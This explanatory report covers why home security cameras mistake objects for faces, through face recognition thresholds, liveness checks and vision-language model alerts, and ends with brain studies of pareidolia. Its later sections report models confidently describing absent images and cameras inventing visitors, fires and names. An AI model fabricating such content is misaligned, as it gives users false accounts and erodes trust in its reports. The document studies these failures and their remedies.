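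Context rules reject detections that make no sense in the scene. Ben-Meshulam's rule that heads are attached to people could reject a face on a flower pot, but not the face of a statue with a body. Applied strictly, it would also reject a visitor who leans so close to the doorbell that only their face is visible. Frigate lets owners filter detections by size and shape. A wheel's bounding box is about as wide as it is high, while a standing person's is much narrower, so a limit on the ratio of width to height could reject the wheel, but it might also reject someone crouching to leave a parcel.

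User corrections help mainly in the longer term. In the thread about false human alerts, a eufy product manager asked an owner to donate the video for training. The object may then become a hard negative for a later version of the model, but this doesn't help the owner that night unless the camera also stores the correction. Another owner in *Please Make it STOP!* was still waiting for a fix after four months. Correcting a wrong name for a real visitor is a separate task because it changes the library of known faces, not the detector.

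None of these sources measured how many false alerts a remedy removes or how many visitors it makes the camera miss. The calculations above suggest which remedy suits which error. Requiring a detection in several frames removes brief, random errors, but it doesn't remove a pot that scores highly in every frame, which needs a rule about its location.

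## What happens when a false face reaches the recognition stage

If the detector mistakes a flower pot for a face and the owner has turned on face recognition, a second model compares the pot with the people the owner has named. The resulting alert may report an unfamiliar face or even give someone's name, and in some homes the recognition result also operates a door lock.

### From a crop to a name

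The software first crops the detected face and aligns it, using the detector's landmarks to rotate and scale the crop so that the eyes, nose and mouth corners land in standard positions. Since RetinaFace predicts landmarks for any object, alignment would also work on an electrical outlet, and would move its slots to the standard eye positions.

The recognition model then turns the crop into a list of numbers called an embedding. *On Pairwise Quantile Regression* (2026) explains that developers train a network to name the people in a large set of labelled photographs, then use the output of its second-to-last layer as the embedding. Two pictures of the same person should give similar embeddings, even if that person was not in the training set.

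The usual way to compare two embeddings, f and g, is cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions:

s(f, g) = (f · g) / (‖f‖ × ‖g‖)

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose an owner has stored Anna as (1, 0) and Ben as (0, 1). A visitor with the embedding (0.96, 0.28) has a similarity of 0.96 with Anna and 0.28 with Ben. The software picks the most similar profile and accepts it if the similarity reaches a threshold. *A Lightweight Face Quality Assessment Framework to Improve Face Verification Performance* (2025) uses a threshold of 0.5 for CCTV pictures, at which the software would identify this visitor as Anna.

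An outlet might have the embedding (0.6, 0.8). Its similarity with Ben is 0.8, so the software would identify it as Ben. With a threshold of 0.9, the software would label the outlet an unfamiliar face, but it would also label Ben unfamiliar if he wore a hood and scored 0.85. Raising the threshold lowers the false acceptance rate, which is the share of comparisons between different people that pass. It also raises the false rejection rate, which is the share of comparisons of the same person that fail.

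A larger library also gives a false face more chances to match. If a crop has a 0.1% chance of matching each profile, and these chances are independent, it has a 0.6% chance of matching at least one of six profiles. The chance rises to 4.9% with 50 profiles, which is Ring's limit according to T3's *Ring's Familiar Faces feature arrives in the UK*.

According to Google, a Nest camera alert can name a familiar face, report an unfamiliar one or, if the match is uncertain, mention only a person. A simple system could produce these three outcomes with two thresholds, for example by treating a similarity above 0.7 as familiar, one below 0.4 as unfamiliar and anything in between as uncertain. Google doesn't explain on its help page what method the cameras use.

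### Why unrecognisable pictures match each other

None of these steps checks that the crop shows a face. *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition* (Deng, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) points out that a recognition system will assign a non-face to a known identity unless a further step, typically a threshold, prevents it. In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) set their software to compute an embedding even when its detector found no face, because they wanted results even for badly degraded pictures.

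Deng, Xiong and colleagues at Amazon found that the embeddings of face pictures too poor to recognize gather in one place rather than scattering among those of known people. They took 10,000 photographs of faces and degraded a tenth of them with blur, low resolution, rotation or covered features. When they grouped all the pictures by embedding, one group was more than a hundred times as large as any other. They found a similar group among the faces that a detector had picked out of the WIDER FACE dataset. It contained blurred, dark and partly hidden faces that didn't look alike.

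The model places two hard-to-recognise pictures about as close together as two good pictures of one person. It therefore tends to match poor pictures of different people, and to miss the match between a poor and a good picture of the same person. Deng, Xiong and colleagues mention non-faces among their hard-to-recognise pictures but give no separate result for non-faces, so the claim that a wheel or a flower pot would fall into the same group is an inference.

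They used the group to decide when the system should not attempt a match. If u is the group's average embedding, scaled to length 1, and f is the embedding of a new crop, also of length 1, the crop's recognisability score is

e = 1 − u · f

The system answers "unsure" for any crop that scores below 0.60. In one test, with the matching threshold set so that only one in 100,000 comparisons between different people passed, the system missed 45.4% of true matches. It missed only 18.9% when it treated every unsure pair as different people.

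Rejecting more pairs leads to fewer missed matches because the unrecognisable pictures had been causing false matches with high similarity, which forced the threshold up for all the other pictures. Without those pairs, a lower threshold is strict enough.

If an owner's library contains only good pictures, the system should usually label a false face as unfamiliar, not as "Mom". Cuellar and colleagues found something similar for degraded faces. They compared 167 synthetic faces at a time with a library of 167 good pictures, and repeated this with 256 random samples. The highest rate of false matches was about a twentieth of the highest rate of missed matches. False matches generally became rarer as the faces became more degraded, except with low contrast or excessive brightness. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) warns that strong blur or very low resolution can also increase false identifications.

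### When a bad snapshot enters a profile

A profile built from doorbell footage may come to include incorrect snapshots. Google tells owners to remove them as soon as possible, because this makes the camera less likely to misidentify the person again.

Suppose Anna's profile is the average of three good snapshots, all (1, 0), and one picture of a flower pot at (0, 1). The average is (0.75, 0.25), which has a similarity of 0.32 with the next picture of the pot. Without the bad snapshot, the similarity would be zero. With three pictures of the pot in the profile, it rises to 0.71, and a camera with a threshold of 0.5 would announce Anna whenever the detector mistook the pot for a face. Software that compares a crop with each snapshot separately would do so with only one picture of the pot in the profile.

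Giving poor pictures less weight can limit the damage. When Deng, Xiong and colleagues weighted each picture in a set by the square of its recognisability score, the share of missed matches fell from 11.4% to 6.3%, again with one false match allowed per 100,000 comparisons. When they kept only the best picture in each set, the share of missed matches rose to 22.0%, so the weaker pictures were still useful.

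Later work has looked for better measures of whether a picture is usable. In *Recognizability Embedding Enhancement for Very Low-Resolution Face Recognition and Quality Estimation*, Chai, Ng and colleagues (2023) also found the group of unrecognisable pictures and trained a model to move the embeddings of difficult faces away from it. *FROQ* (2025) notes that researchers now usually define the quality of a face picture as its usefulness for recognition, and typically measure this by how likely the picture is to cause false matches.

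Tu, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *TransFIRA*, measure this usefulness by comparing two similarities:

separation = similarity to the person's own average − similarity to the nearest other person's average

A picture with a similarity of 0.6 to the average for the person it shows and 0.5 to the nearest average for anyone else has a separation of 0.1, so it is usable. If the two values were reversed, the model would choose the wrong person. Tu and colleagues train the model to predict the separation from the picture alone, because the person at the door has not yet been identified. They stress that the result depends on the recognition model and that appearance is a poor guide, since a model may recognise a blurred face and fail on a sharp one.

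But a flower pot has no identity, so it has no correct separation. A predictor trained only on pictures of people could give it a high separation by accident, much as a detector can give an unfamiliar object a high confidence score.

*Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) instead uses the other stored pictures of the best-matching person. If the visitor really is Anna, her other snapshots should also rank high among the matches. A pot that happens to resemble one snapshot of Anna would probably not resemble the rest, so this check might catch it, provided most of the snapshots in her profile really show her.

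### The Nest doorbell and the Batman shirt

In 2018, a Georgia man named B.J. May came to his front door wearing a T-shirt with a cartoon Batman on it. His Nest Hello doorbell evidently detected the print as a face. It treated Batman as an unknown visitor, and the linked Nest x Yale lock locked the door. May described the incident on Twitter. In KTVU's *Mistaken Identity*, he explains that the system locks the door when it detects an unknown face, in case the owner forgot to lock it.

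According to KTVU, the man got in with his PIN, though the story is often told as if his doorbell had locked him out. GeekWire also described it that way, but mentioned in the same article that he could easily have got in with his PIN or the Nest app. The system never unlocked the door for familiar faces, so he would have needed another way to open a locked door even if the camera had recognised him.

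The recognition stage's result for the print was arguably correct, since Batman was not in May's library, but the system mistakenly treated the print as a visitor.

How the camera processed May's own face is less clear. KTVU's report suggests that it picked out the print instead. But under Google's current rule, a camera that detects a familiar and an unfamiliar face at the same time sends an alert about the unfamiliar one, so it could recognise May correctly and still report a stranger. Google's help page describes the present system, so applying this rule to the 2018 system is an inference.

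A later experiment makes it plausible that the doorbell found both faces. Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*, photographed people wearing 100 different T-shirts printed with realistic faces. When the wearers stood normally, all three detectors tested found both the real and the printed face every time. RetinaFace gave each an average score of 0.98, so no confidence threshold would have separated them. A cartoon Batman would probably score lower than these realistic prints.

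Google's rule is sensible when a stranger arrives with someone from the household, but under the same rule one false face can hide a correct match.

Besides mirrors, Google's help page lists printed shirts and screens as things that can confuse the camera. A dog on a T-shirt might trigger an animal alert, and the camera might mistake someone on television for a person in the room. According to the page, the camera may also have trouble telling close relatives apart. In that case it matches a real face to the wrong person, so removing posters and mirrors would not prevent the error.

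A picture of someone whose face is in the library can cause an error even if the match is correct. This reportedly happened in China in 2018, when a traffic camera recorded a face in a bus advertisement as a jaywalker. A stricter matching threshold doesn't solve this problem, because the picture does show that person.

Staff at a Sainsbury's supermarket in London wrongly ejected Matt Arnold in August 2026. The software's supplier, Facewatch, said the system had correctly identified someone else and staff approached the wrong man, according to IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's Facing Scrutiny Over 200-Store Facial Recognition Expansion After Misidentification Chaos*. That would make this case different again from the earlier ones, but Arnold, quoted in LBC's *Sainsbury's suspends facial recognition technology at south London branch*, said he had seen his own face circled on a monitor.

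### Liveness and depth checks

A liveness check tests whether a detected face belongs to a living person in front of the camera. Software can look for the texture of paper, the interference patterns that appear when a camera films a screen, or small movements such as blinking. A depth sensor measures the distance to each point on the face. The tip of a real nose is roughly ten centimetres closer to the camera than the ears, while all the points on a poster lie in one plane.

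Depth sensing requires extra hardware, and it doesn't catch every depicted face. A statue has the shape of a real face, and Ibsen and colleagues note that a hand or an object under a T-shirt can give a printed face enough depth to pass a depth check. They cite an earlier test of five detection methods, some of them using depth data, on the same T-shirts. The best method had an error rate of about 12.5% at the setting where it mistook prints for real faces as often as real faces for prints.

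Ibsen and colleagues got much better results by looking at where the face was on the body. Their program finds the top of the highest person in the picture and the top of the lowest face. If the top of the face is far below the top of the person, the face is probably on a shirt. This separated all 1,608 pictures of T-shirt faces from 152 ordinary ones, but every picture showed one person in front of a plain white wall.

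The method as described would fail at a front door when a parent arrived with a small child, because the child's face is far below the top of the parent's head. A doorbell would need to compare each face with the body it belongs to, which is harder when people overlap. With that change, it could probably have rejected the Batman print. A poster or television picture of a whole person would still pass, since the face is in the right place on the body.

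Liveness checks also tend to do worse in conditions unlike those they were trained on. *Deep Learning Models for Robust Facial Liveness Detection* (2025) tested models on datasets other than the one used for training, and accuracy fell to between 35% and 70% in most cases. Guessing between real and fake would be about 50% accurate if both were equally common.

Distance adds to the difficulty. Igene, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Long-Range Video Presentation Attack Detection* that nearly all earlier datasets show faces at less than about a metre. They filmed people at five distances from 1 to 100 metres with a professional-style camera and a phone, and trained four networks to distinguish uncovered live faces, fakes such as prints and masks, and live people wearing things like hats or scarves. With phone video, the best network's accuracy fell from 99.5% at 1 metre to 98.7% at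 10 metres and 93.9% at 75 metres.

Those first two figures may be too optimistic for a doorbell. The phone used a zoom lens, while a doorbell has a wide view and records a face at the same distance with fewer pixels. The networks were also trained on all of these distances and both cameras, so the test was easier than one with a new camera at an unfamiliar door.

A check may reject real people, which is its main drawback. The best network in this test classified 99.8% of the fakes correctly but only 96.5% of the uncovered live faces. If that 3.5% error rate applied to whole visits and not only to short clips, it would affect about one visitor every two days at the doorbell in the earlier example, which has 15 visitors a day. Some of these errors would be harmless, because the network may only have classified the person as wearing a hat.

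If a phone fails to recognise someone, they can try again. A visitor has no such chance if a doorbell discards every face that fails a liveness check, and the owner may never learn that anyone came. It would be safer to use the result of the check to change the wording of the alert, or to prevent a doubtful face from unlocking the door.

### Familiar-face features in late 2026

Ring launched its Familiar Faces feature in the United States in late 2025 and in Britain in 2026. Owners have to switch it on, and the software deletes unnamed faces after 30 days, according to T3. If the detector mistakes a flower pot for a face, the software could therefore store it as an unnamed person for a month.

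Teknofilo's *Ring lanza Rostros reconocidos* reports that Ring estimates the feature's range in good light at about 3 to 4 metres for 2K and 4K cameras and 2 metres for 1080p models. The feature doesn't work with Ring's end-to-end encryption. The reviewer in T3's *Ring's latest AI feature* liked it but found duplicate profiles, and it sometimes labelled her "unknown" after she put her hair in a ponytail or her hood up. She also found that visitors had to be in clear view for a few seconds. Such a requirement might filter out a false face that appears in a single frame, but not a face printed on a shirt.

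BGR's *This Popular Video Doorbell Feature Is Leading To Lawsuits* reports that familiar-face features are unavailable in Illinois and Texas. It also reports that Google and Ring's owner, Amazon, face proposed class actions over collecting people's facial data without consent. These lawsuits concern real passers-by, whose faces a camera may process even if the owner never names them.

Google began using clothing as a cue to identity only recently. Hall (2026) described it in June as a coming feature in *Google Home cameras will soon recognise you through your fashion sense*. A camera that had learned to associate the Batman shirt with May might have used it to recognise him. But the camera could also mistake a stranger for a family member who has a similar coat. Clothing is a weaker cue than a face because people change clothes daily and many own the same ones.

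Apple announced its own doorbell and cameras, made with LG, in October 2026. Digitec's *Apple launches "Home Collection"* reports that they recognise familiar faces and go on sale in December. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Home App* reports that Apple's Home app can already use the owner's photo library to name people in alerts and written summaries.

Apple seems to rely on face recognition only when a mistake would do little harm. The lock announced with the cameras opens with a nearby iPhone or Apple Watch, a tap, a PIN or a physical key, and Digitec doesn't mention opening it by face. HomeView, an Apple household screen announced at about the same time, recognises up to six people, but it shows someone's messages and calendar only if their iPhone or iPad is also nearby and was recently unlocked (FutureFive, *Apple launches HomeView smart home screen with Siri AI*, 2026).

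The Russian site AppleInsider.ru, in *Apple показала заменитель Face ID, а вы и не заметили*, attributes this to the lack of the depth sensors that an iPhone uses for Face ID. A photograph of the owner held up to the screen might pass for the owner's face, but would not be enough without the phone.

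## What happens when a language model describes the scene

If a detector mistakes a flower pot for a person, the owner gets an alert labeled "person". A vision-language model given the same clip may also describe the person's clothes and actions. Wyze, Ring, Blink and Google offer cameras that generate such descriptions, and some have reported fires and bears that weren't there.

### From an image to a sentence

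A typical VLM starts with an image encoder, which cuts the picture into small patches and computes a list of numbers for each. Another layer converts these lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model processes them together with the prompt, a written instruction such as "Describe this clip". It then gives every word it knows a probability of coming next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which may be only parts of words.) The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words:

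P(sentence) = Π P(wₜ | image, prompt, w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

Each word in the description depends on the prompt and the words before it as well as the image. In training, the model also learns which words usually occur together, whatever the image shows.

Suppose a clip shows only a flower pot, and the model's next word will be either "person" or "pot". Descriptions of doorbell clips mention people far more often than pots, which adds 2 to the score for "person". In daylight the image adds 4 to the score for "pot", so "pot" leads by 2 and has a probability of 88%. At night the image might add only 1. "Person" then leads by 1, with a probability of 73%, and the sentence may continue with "is standing on the porch", because those words often follow "person". These numbers are invented, and a real network doesn't separate the two influences so neatly.

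A detector returns nothing if no candidate reaches its threshold, but a VLM always produces some text. It can write that the porch is empty, but only if that answer is likely enough, and people rarely write captions about what is missing from a picture. Jacobs explains in *Ring adds AI summaries to video alerts, describing what your camera sees* that Ring limits its descriptions to the most relevant subject and action. If the clip contains nothing relevant, the model may still name a subject.

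The VLM may also receive information from the earlier stages. According to Google's *Gemini for Home*, software on the camera selects key frames and sends them to the cloud with other data about the event. Gemini, Google's family of AI models, then uses the frames and data to write its descriptions. Google doesn't say there whether the data includes the detector's labels. If it does, a false "person" label could make the VLM more likely to write about a person.

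### What the cameras have written

In May 2026, The Wall Street Journal collected owners' stories about these descriptions. Hindustan Times' *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?* carries the article, which includes these examples:

| Camera | Description | What was there |
|---|---|---|
| Wyze | The neighbour's house is on fire | Brake lights in the dark |
| Wyze | A tornado | A funnel-shaped reflection in the window |
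| Ring | A dark-coloured bear on the paved area | A large raccoon |
| Blink | Someone at the sliding glass door | The reflection of the owner's niece, who was indoors |
| Blink | A brown bear in the yard | The owner sweeping in brown clothes |
| Blink | A person jumping from the roof | The owner standing up quickly |

The Wyze owner hurried out of her office before she played the video and saw the car. David Doermann, a computer scientist quoted in the article and in the University at Buffalo's *Security cameras are failing spectacularly at common sense* (2026), said such systems recognise visual patterns very well but have no common sense. A red glow in a driveway at night looks a bit like fire but is far more likely to come from a car.

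Other errors involve smaller details. The reviewer in Digital Camera World's *Ring cameras now have AI commentary* got an alert about a person walking with a tumbler, but the video showed someone pushing a stroller. In the same site's *Ring camera's A.I. is fooled by these very normal types of wildlife*, a Ring camera identified a European badger as a skunk. The writer suspected that the training data favoured American animals, but had no confirmation from Ring.

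Some descriptions include people who were not there. The niece in the reflection was real but on the other side of the glass. In Gizmodo's *Google Nest Cam Outdoor (2025) Review*, a summary of the day counted one person as two, a person in a teal jacket who left and someone with a backpack who came in. It also turned the reviewer's two dogs into several dogs and a cat, and described him as sitting down to look into a box he was only carrying out. The summary seems not to have linked separate clips of the same person, so it could have been wrong even if each clip's description had been correct. The reviewer found the basic alerts about people and animals generally good.

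Android Authority's *Google Home is hallucinating fictional identities* (2025) reports stranger cases. One user took out the trash himself, but his summary attributed it to "Michael", a name he had never entered. A man who lives alone appeared in his summary as "Sarah". Another user's device reported that his friend David had visited and vacuumed the living room, although David had not come and nobody had vacuumed. The David case is the clearest example of an invented visitor, but it comes from a single online comment, and Android Authority found no verification for the others either.

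When the first user asked about Michael, Google's assistant reportedly answered that the camera could identify faces he hadn't named. The model generates its explanations in the same way as its descriptions, so this answer isn't evidence of how the error happened. Google told Android Authority that the descriptions rely on its familiar-face feature, which it was working to improve. But poor face matching would normally produce a wrong name from the owner's library, and "Michael" was apparently not in it. A commenter suggested that the language model had supplied a name that fitted the sentence.

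None of these errors began with an object that looks like a face, and nobody has published how often they occur. Wyze told the newspaper its descriptions are usually accurate, and Ring said its own may occasionally be imprecise.

### Testing whether the answer depends on the face

A VLM may mention a person in its answer for reasons other than the face-like arrangement. Chen and colleagues, at Leiden University, tested this with 4,522 regions from the Faces in Things dataset, each cropped tightly around an illusory face. Annotators had labelled 1,114 of these faces as human-like and the other 3,408 as animals, cartoons, aliens or something else.

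Six models had to assign each crop to one of five categories: human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. Three, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM, are VLMs that generate text. Two versions of CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, chose the category whose text best matched the crop. A vision transformer (ViT) without text input chose the category whose annotated examples had, on average, the features most similar to the crop's.

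In the main version of the test, the prompt defined "human" as "a human face" and "other" as "none of the above". On the 3,408 faces that people had judged non-human, LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" for 56%, Qwen2-VL for 51%, the larger CLIP for 45%, the smaller CLIP for 15%, and SmolVLM and the ViT for less than 5%. RetinaFace found a face in only about 1% of all the regions, but it could report nothing, whereas the other models had to pick a category.

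Chen and colleagues then made three control images for each of 400 non-human faces. The first was a background crop from the same photograph, with similar lighting but no illusory face. The second was the face region cut into 64 tiles and shuffled. The third was a plain patch in the face region's average colour, which shows how a model answers when there is nothing to see. They also tested most of the models on photographs of real faces. The table gives the share of "human" answers.

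| Model | Illusory face | Background | Shuffled | Average colour | Real faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59% | 12% | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51% | 52% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% | 93% |
| CLIP, smaller | 19% | 28% | 86% | 31% | 71% |
| CLIP, larger | 44% | 50% | 87% | 87% | – |
| ViT | 5% | 9% | 8% | 0.5% | – |

They call the difference between the first column and a control pareidolic selectivity:

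selectivity = share of "human" for the illusory faces − share of "human" for the control

LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" for 59% of the original regions and 25% of the shuffled ones, a difference of 34 percentage points, so the arrangement clearly contributed to its answers. It doesn't account for all of them, and some shuffled tiles may have kept a recognisable part, such as an eye-like hole.

Qwen2-VL has a selectivity of about −8 points for the same control. It output "human" about as often for a random piece of background as for an illusory face, and it did so for every plain patch. Its results on the illusory faces alone look much like those of LLaVA-1.5.

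The plain patches also caused errors when the models could answer freely. Chen and colleagues asked the three VLMs to describe 20 of these patches in a few words. LLaVA-1.5 usually described a wall and SmolVLM a solid colour. Qwen2-VL described a person all 20 times, for example "a person standing in a room with a white wall". It gave only four different answers and never mentioned the patch's colour. It described the same person when given the same request with no image, so it treated a plain patch much like a missing image and took its answer from the prompt and its training. However, it mostly described the shuffled regions as mosaics and patterns, so it did use the image when there was texture to describe.

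### Why CLIP preferred shuffled faces

Breaking up the face made CLIP more likely to answer "human". The smaller version gave that answer for 86% of the shuffled regions but only 71% of the real faces. It labelled most of the other real faces "alien".

CLIP turns the picture and each category text into embeddings and picks the text with the highest cosine similarity, as a face recognition model picks the most similar profile. But this test set no minimum similarity, so CLIP always had to pick one of the texts. Suppose a shuffled picture has a similarity of 0.21 with "a human face", 0.20 with "an animal face" and 0.15 with "none of the above". CLIP picks "a human face", although 0.21 may be a poor match. "None of the above" describes no particular picture, so almost no picture has a high similarity with it. In the real test, the smaller CLIP assigned only 0.5% of the shuffled regions to "other".

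Shuffling adds straight edges between the tiles, which might have misled the model. Drawing a grid over the intact regions raised the smaller CLIP's share of "human" answers from 19% to 72%. But the edges can't be the whole explanation, because heavily blurred regions have no such edges and the share was still 84%.

Chen and colleagues then gave CLIP four texts per category. Those for "other" described actual pictures, such as "household objects without a face". The smaller CLIP now assigned 62% of the shuffled regions and 98% of the plain patches to "other". On the 400 test regions, it labeled 36% of illusory faces, 22% of shuffled regions and 0% of plain patches as "human". The new texts also extended "human" to human-like patterns in objects, which may be why the figure for illusory faces rose. Even with these texts, the larger CLIP labeled as "human" 58% of regions scrambled by another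 method, which keeps the strength of each wave of light and dark but moves the waves out of alignment.

SmolVLM was far less likely than CLIP to label an illusory face "human". It did so for about 19 of the 400 illusory faces and only one of the shuffled ones, and it labelled nearly 90% of all the illusory faces "other". This would suit a doorbell, but with the same prompt it also labelled 7% of the real faces "other". When the prompt gave only the category names, it missed 1.5% of the real faces.

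### How the prompt changes the answer

The other VLMs were much more sensitive to the prompt's wording. Chen and colleagues tried three prompts on the same pictures. One listed only the category names, and another, the main version, also defined them. The third added the hint "This crop may contain a face-like pattern" and extended "human" to include human-like face patterns. The table shows the share of "human" answers for the 400 non-human faces and their controls.

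| Model and prompt | Illusory face | Background | Shuffled | Average colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, names only | 11% | 17% | 6% | 12% |
| LLaVA-1.5, definitions | 59% | 12% | 25% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, hint | 96% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL, names only | 9% | 8% | 11% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL, definitions | 51% | 52% | 59% | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL, hint | 80% | 86% | 99% | 100% |

LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" more often for the illusory faces than for each of the three controls only when the prompt included the definitions. With the hint, it answered "human" for nearly everything. The wider category could explain why more illusory faces counted as human, but not why a plain patch of colour did. SmolVLM's share of "human" answers stayed between 4% and 6% with all three prompts.

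Chen and colleagues attribute the "human" labels partly to the meaning of the word "face". In captions, it mostly refers to people's faces, so a model trained on them may learn that a face is human unless something indicates otherwise. In support, they found that CLIP's embedding of "a face" is closer to "a human face" than to the other category texts. They also point out that the ViT, which uses no text, rarely gave the label "human". That comparison is less convincing because the ViT, unlike the other models, had annotated examples of animal-like and cartoon-like illusory faces to match against.

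Prompting a camera's model to look for people could have a similar effect. "Describe the person at the door" implies that someone is there, and even "Is there a person?" includes only one possible subject. Naming concrete alternatives, such as an empty porch or a parked car, might help, as it did with CLIP. A developer could check this by running each prompt on clips of empty porches as well as clips with visitors.

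Adding a VLM to check the detector's crops could also give false reassurance. With the definitions prompt, Qwen2-VL would have confirmed about half of the illusory faces and about half of the random background crops as human.

There is some evidence that prompts matter with real home-camera footage. In *SmartHome-Bench*, a study from the University of Washington and Wyze, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked VLMs whether 1,203 home-camera clips showed anything abnormal, such as a break-in or a bear in the yard. One prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer. Another defined abnormal events and told the model to describe the clip and give its reasoning before answering. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 46% of the clips were normal, so we can calculate how many of those each model wrongly flagged.

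| Model and prompt | Abnormal clips found | Normal clips wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yes or no | 81% | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, step by step | 60% | 14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, yes or no | 26% | 6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, step by step | 64% | 15% |

The longer prompt made Claude more cautious and Gemini less so. The effect resembles moving a threshold, but nobody could have predicted the direction without a test. These models date from 2024, and judging whether an event is abnormal is harder than detecting whether a person is there. Abnormal events are rare at an ordinary doorstep, so even a 14% false alarm rate would make most alerts false.

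### How far the Leiden results apply to cameras

Chen and colleagues tested three small open VLMs, with about two to seven billion parameters, but no camera products. Much more capable models have appeared since, so a doorbell might do much better than Qwen2-VL.

The tight crops also removed context that a camera's model would normally have. A wheel that looks like a face in a close crop is easier to recognise when the whole car is visible. But a detector might pass only its crop to the VLM, which would then lack much of that context too.

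The forced choice probably raised the share of "human" answers as well. The main prompt required the models to choose the single best category if they were uncertain. "Human" meant that the pattern looked like a human face, not that somebody was present, so a person could reasonably choose it for an electrical outlet. The free descriptions of plain patches are better evidence of a false report, because Qwen2-VL mentioned a person when "human" was not offered as an option.

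### Newer models and missing images

More capable models can also describe things that aren't in the input. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about pictures without including the pictures. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. Some descriptions included details such as a car's licence plate. When the prompt contained extra instructions of the kind common in model evaluations, most models confidently described the missing images in 90% to 100% of cases. All of the models date from 2025, and the test didn't include illusory faces.

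Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose medical images that it hadn't received, making each of five requests 200 times. It reported diseases far more often than normal findings, and urgent conditions such as heart attacks were among its most common answers. The camera alerts about fires and tornadoes look similar, but owners' stories aren't enough to establish that the cameras' descriptions lean towards emergencies.

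The wording mattered here too. The models answered test questions less accurately when they were told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when the prompt implied that there was an image. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the models become more conservative when told to guess. Similarly, a camera prompt worded as if a visitor is there may make the model less likely to answer that nobody is.

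A model can answer questions about an image correctly without using the image. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six widely used tests, four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy. A doorbell's model could similarly be right most of the time by writing "A person is standing at the door" for every clip that the detector had labelled "person", and the error would show only in clips without a visitor.

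*Mirage Probes* (2026) turns the comparison into a test for individual answers. It runs a model M on the same question q with the image x and without it:

r(image) = M(x, q)

r(no image) = M(∅, q)

If the two responses agree, the model may not have used the image. But they could also agree because the likely answer is right, so *Mirage Probes* treats the result only as indirect evidence. A camera maker could use blank frames in the same way, and cameras may produce nearly blank frames at night or when something covers the lens.

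Developers can also train a model to decline when an image is missing or doesn't match the question. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (October 2026) points out that ordinary training data contain no such cases, so nothing in training corrects the model when it describes one of these images. After extra training, the paper's model stopped inventing content for blank images. It still sometimes accepted an image of the right kind that was not the one the question was about, and it declined to answer questions about some valid images.

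For a doorbell, that last error doesn't have to mean a missed visitor. Google presents its descriptions as a more detailed alternative to the usual short labels, such as "activity or animal detected". If the model declined to describe a clip, the camera could still send the short label. But that label would also be wrong if the detector had mistaken a flower pot for a person.

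## How people and neural networks process illusory faces

A person who sees a face in a flower pot usually still sees the pot. Researchers have measured how quickly the brain responds to such a face and how long the response lasts. They have also compared the brain's responses with those of neural networks trained on faces, objects or both, to find out which training makes a network respond as people do.

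### The first quarter of a second

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. It locates the activity only roughly, but it can follow changes within a few milliseconds. In *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain*, Wardle, Taubert and colleagues (2020) used MEG to test two explanations of pareidolia. The brain might detect the face almost at once from simple visual features, or it might recognise an object first and later reinterpret its parts as eyes and a mouth.

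The study used 96 photographs: 32 of human faces, 32 of objects with illusory faces, and 32 of similar objects without them. For example, a pepper that seemed to have a face was paired with an ordinary pepper. Twenty online workers rated how easily they could see a face in each picture, from 0 to 10. The average was 9.96 for human faces, 6.27 for illusory faces and 0.70 for the matched objects.

In the MEG experiment, 22 other people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. They had to report whether it was tilted slightly to the left or right, so the task gave them no reason to look for faces. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict from the sensor readings which kind of picture a person was viewing, and tested it on pictures not used in training.

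The classifier was best at telling illusory faces from matched objects about 160 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Its first peak for telling human faces from objects came at the same time, which supports the first explanation. Human faces also produced a second peak at about 260 milliseconds, but illusory faces did not.

Wardle and colleagues repeated the experiment with functional MRI, which is slower but shows more precisely where activity occurs. A classifier could tell illusory faces from matched objects using activity in two areas that respond mainly to faces, but not using activity in areas that respond mainly to objects or scenes.

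### Comparing responses picture by picture

A classifier shows that two kinds of picture produce different responses, but not whether the response to an illusory face is more like the response to a real face or to an object. Representational similarity analysis can answer this. For any moment in the recording, it works as follows:

1. Take the pattern of readings across all 160 sensors for each picture.
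2. Calculate the correlation r between the patterns for two pictures, and record their difference as 1 − r.
3. Do this for every pair. With 96 pictures, there are 4,560 pairs.
4. Write down the differences that a hypothesis predicts for the same pairs.
5. Calculate how well the measured and predicted differences correlate.

The same method can compare a brain with a neural network. Sensor readings and network features have no units in common, but researchers can use each to measure how much the same pictures differ from one another, then compare the two sets of differences.

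The table shows the idea for three pictures, with invented measurements. The outlet has an illusory face, and the blank wall plate doesn't.

| Pair | Prediction if illusory faces are like real faces | Prediction if they are like objects | Early measurement | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human face and outlet | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Human face and blank plate | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Outlet and blank plate | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

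In the early measurement, the outlet is closer to the human face than the blank plate is, but the outlet is still closer to the blank plate than to the human face. Summaries of this research easily confuse these two comparisons.

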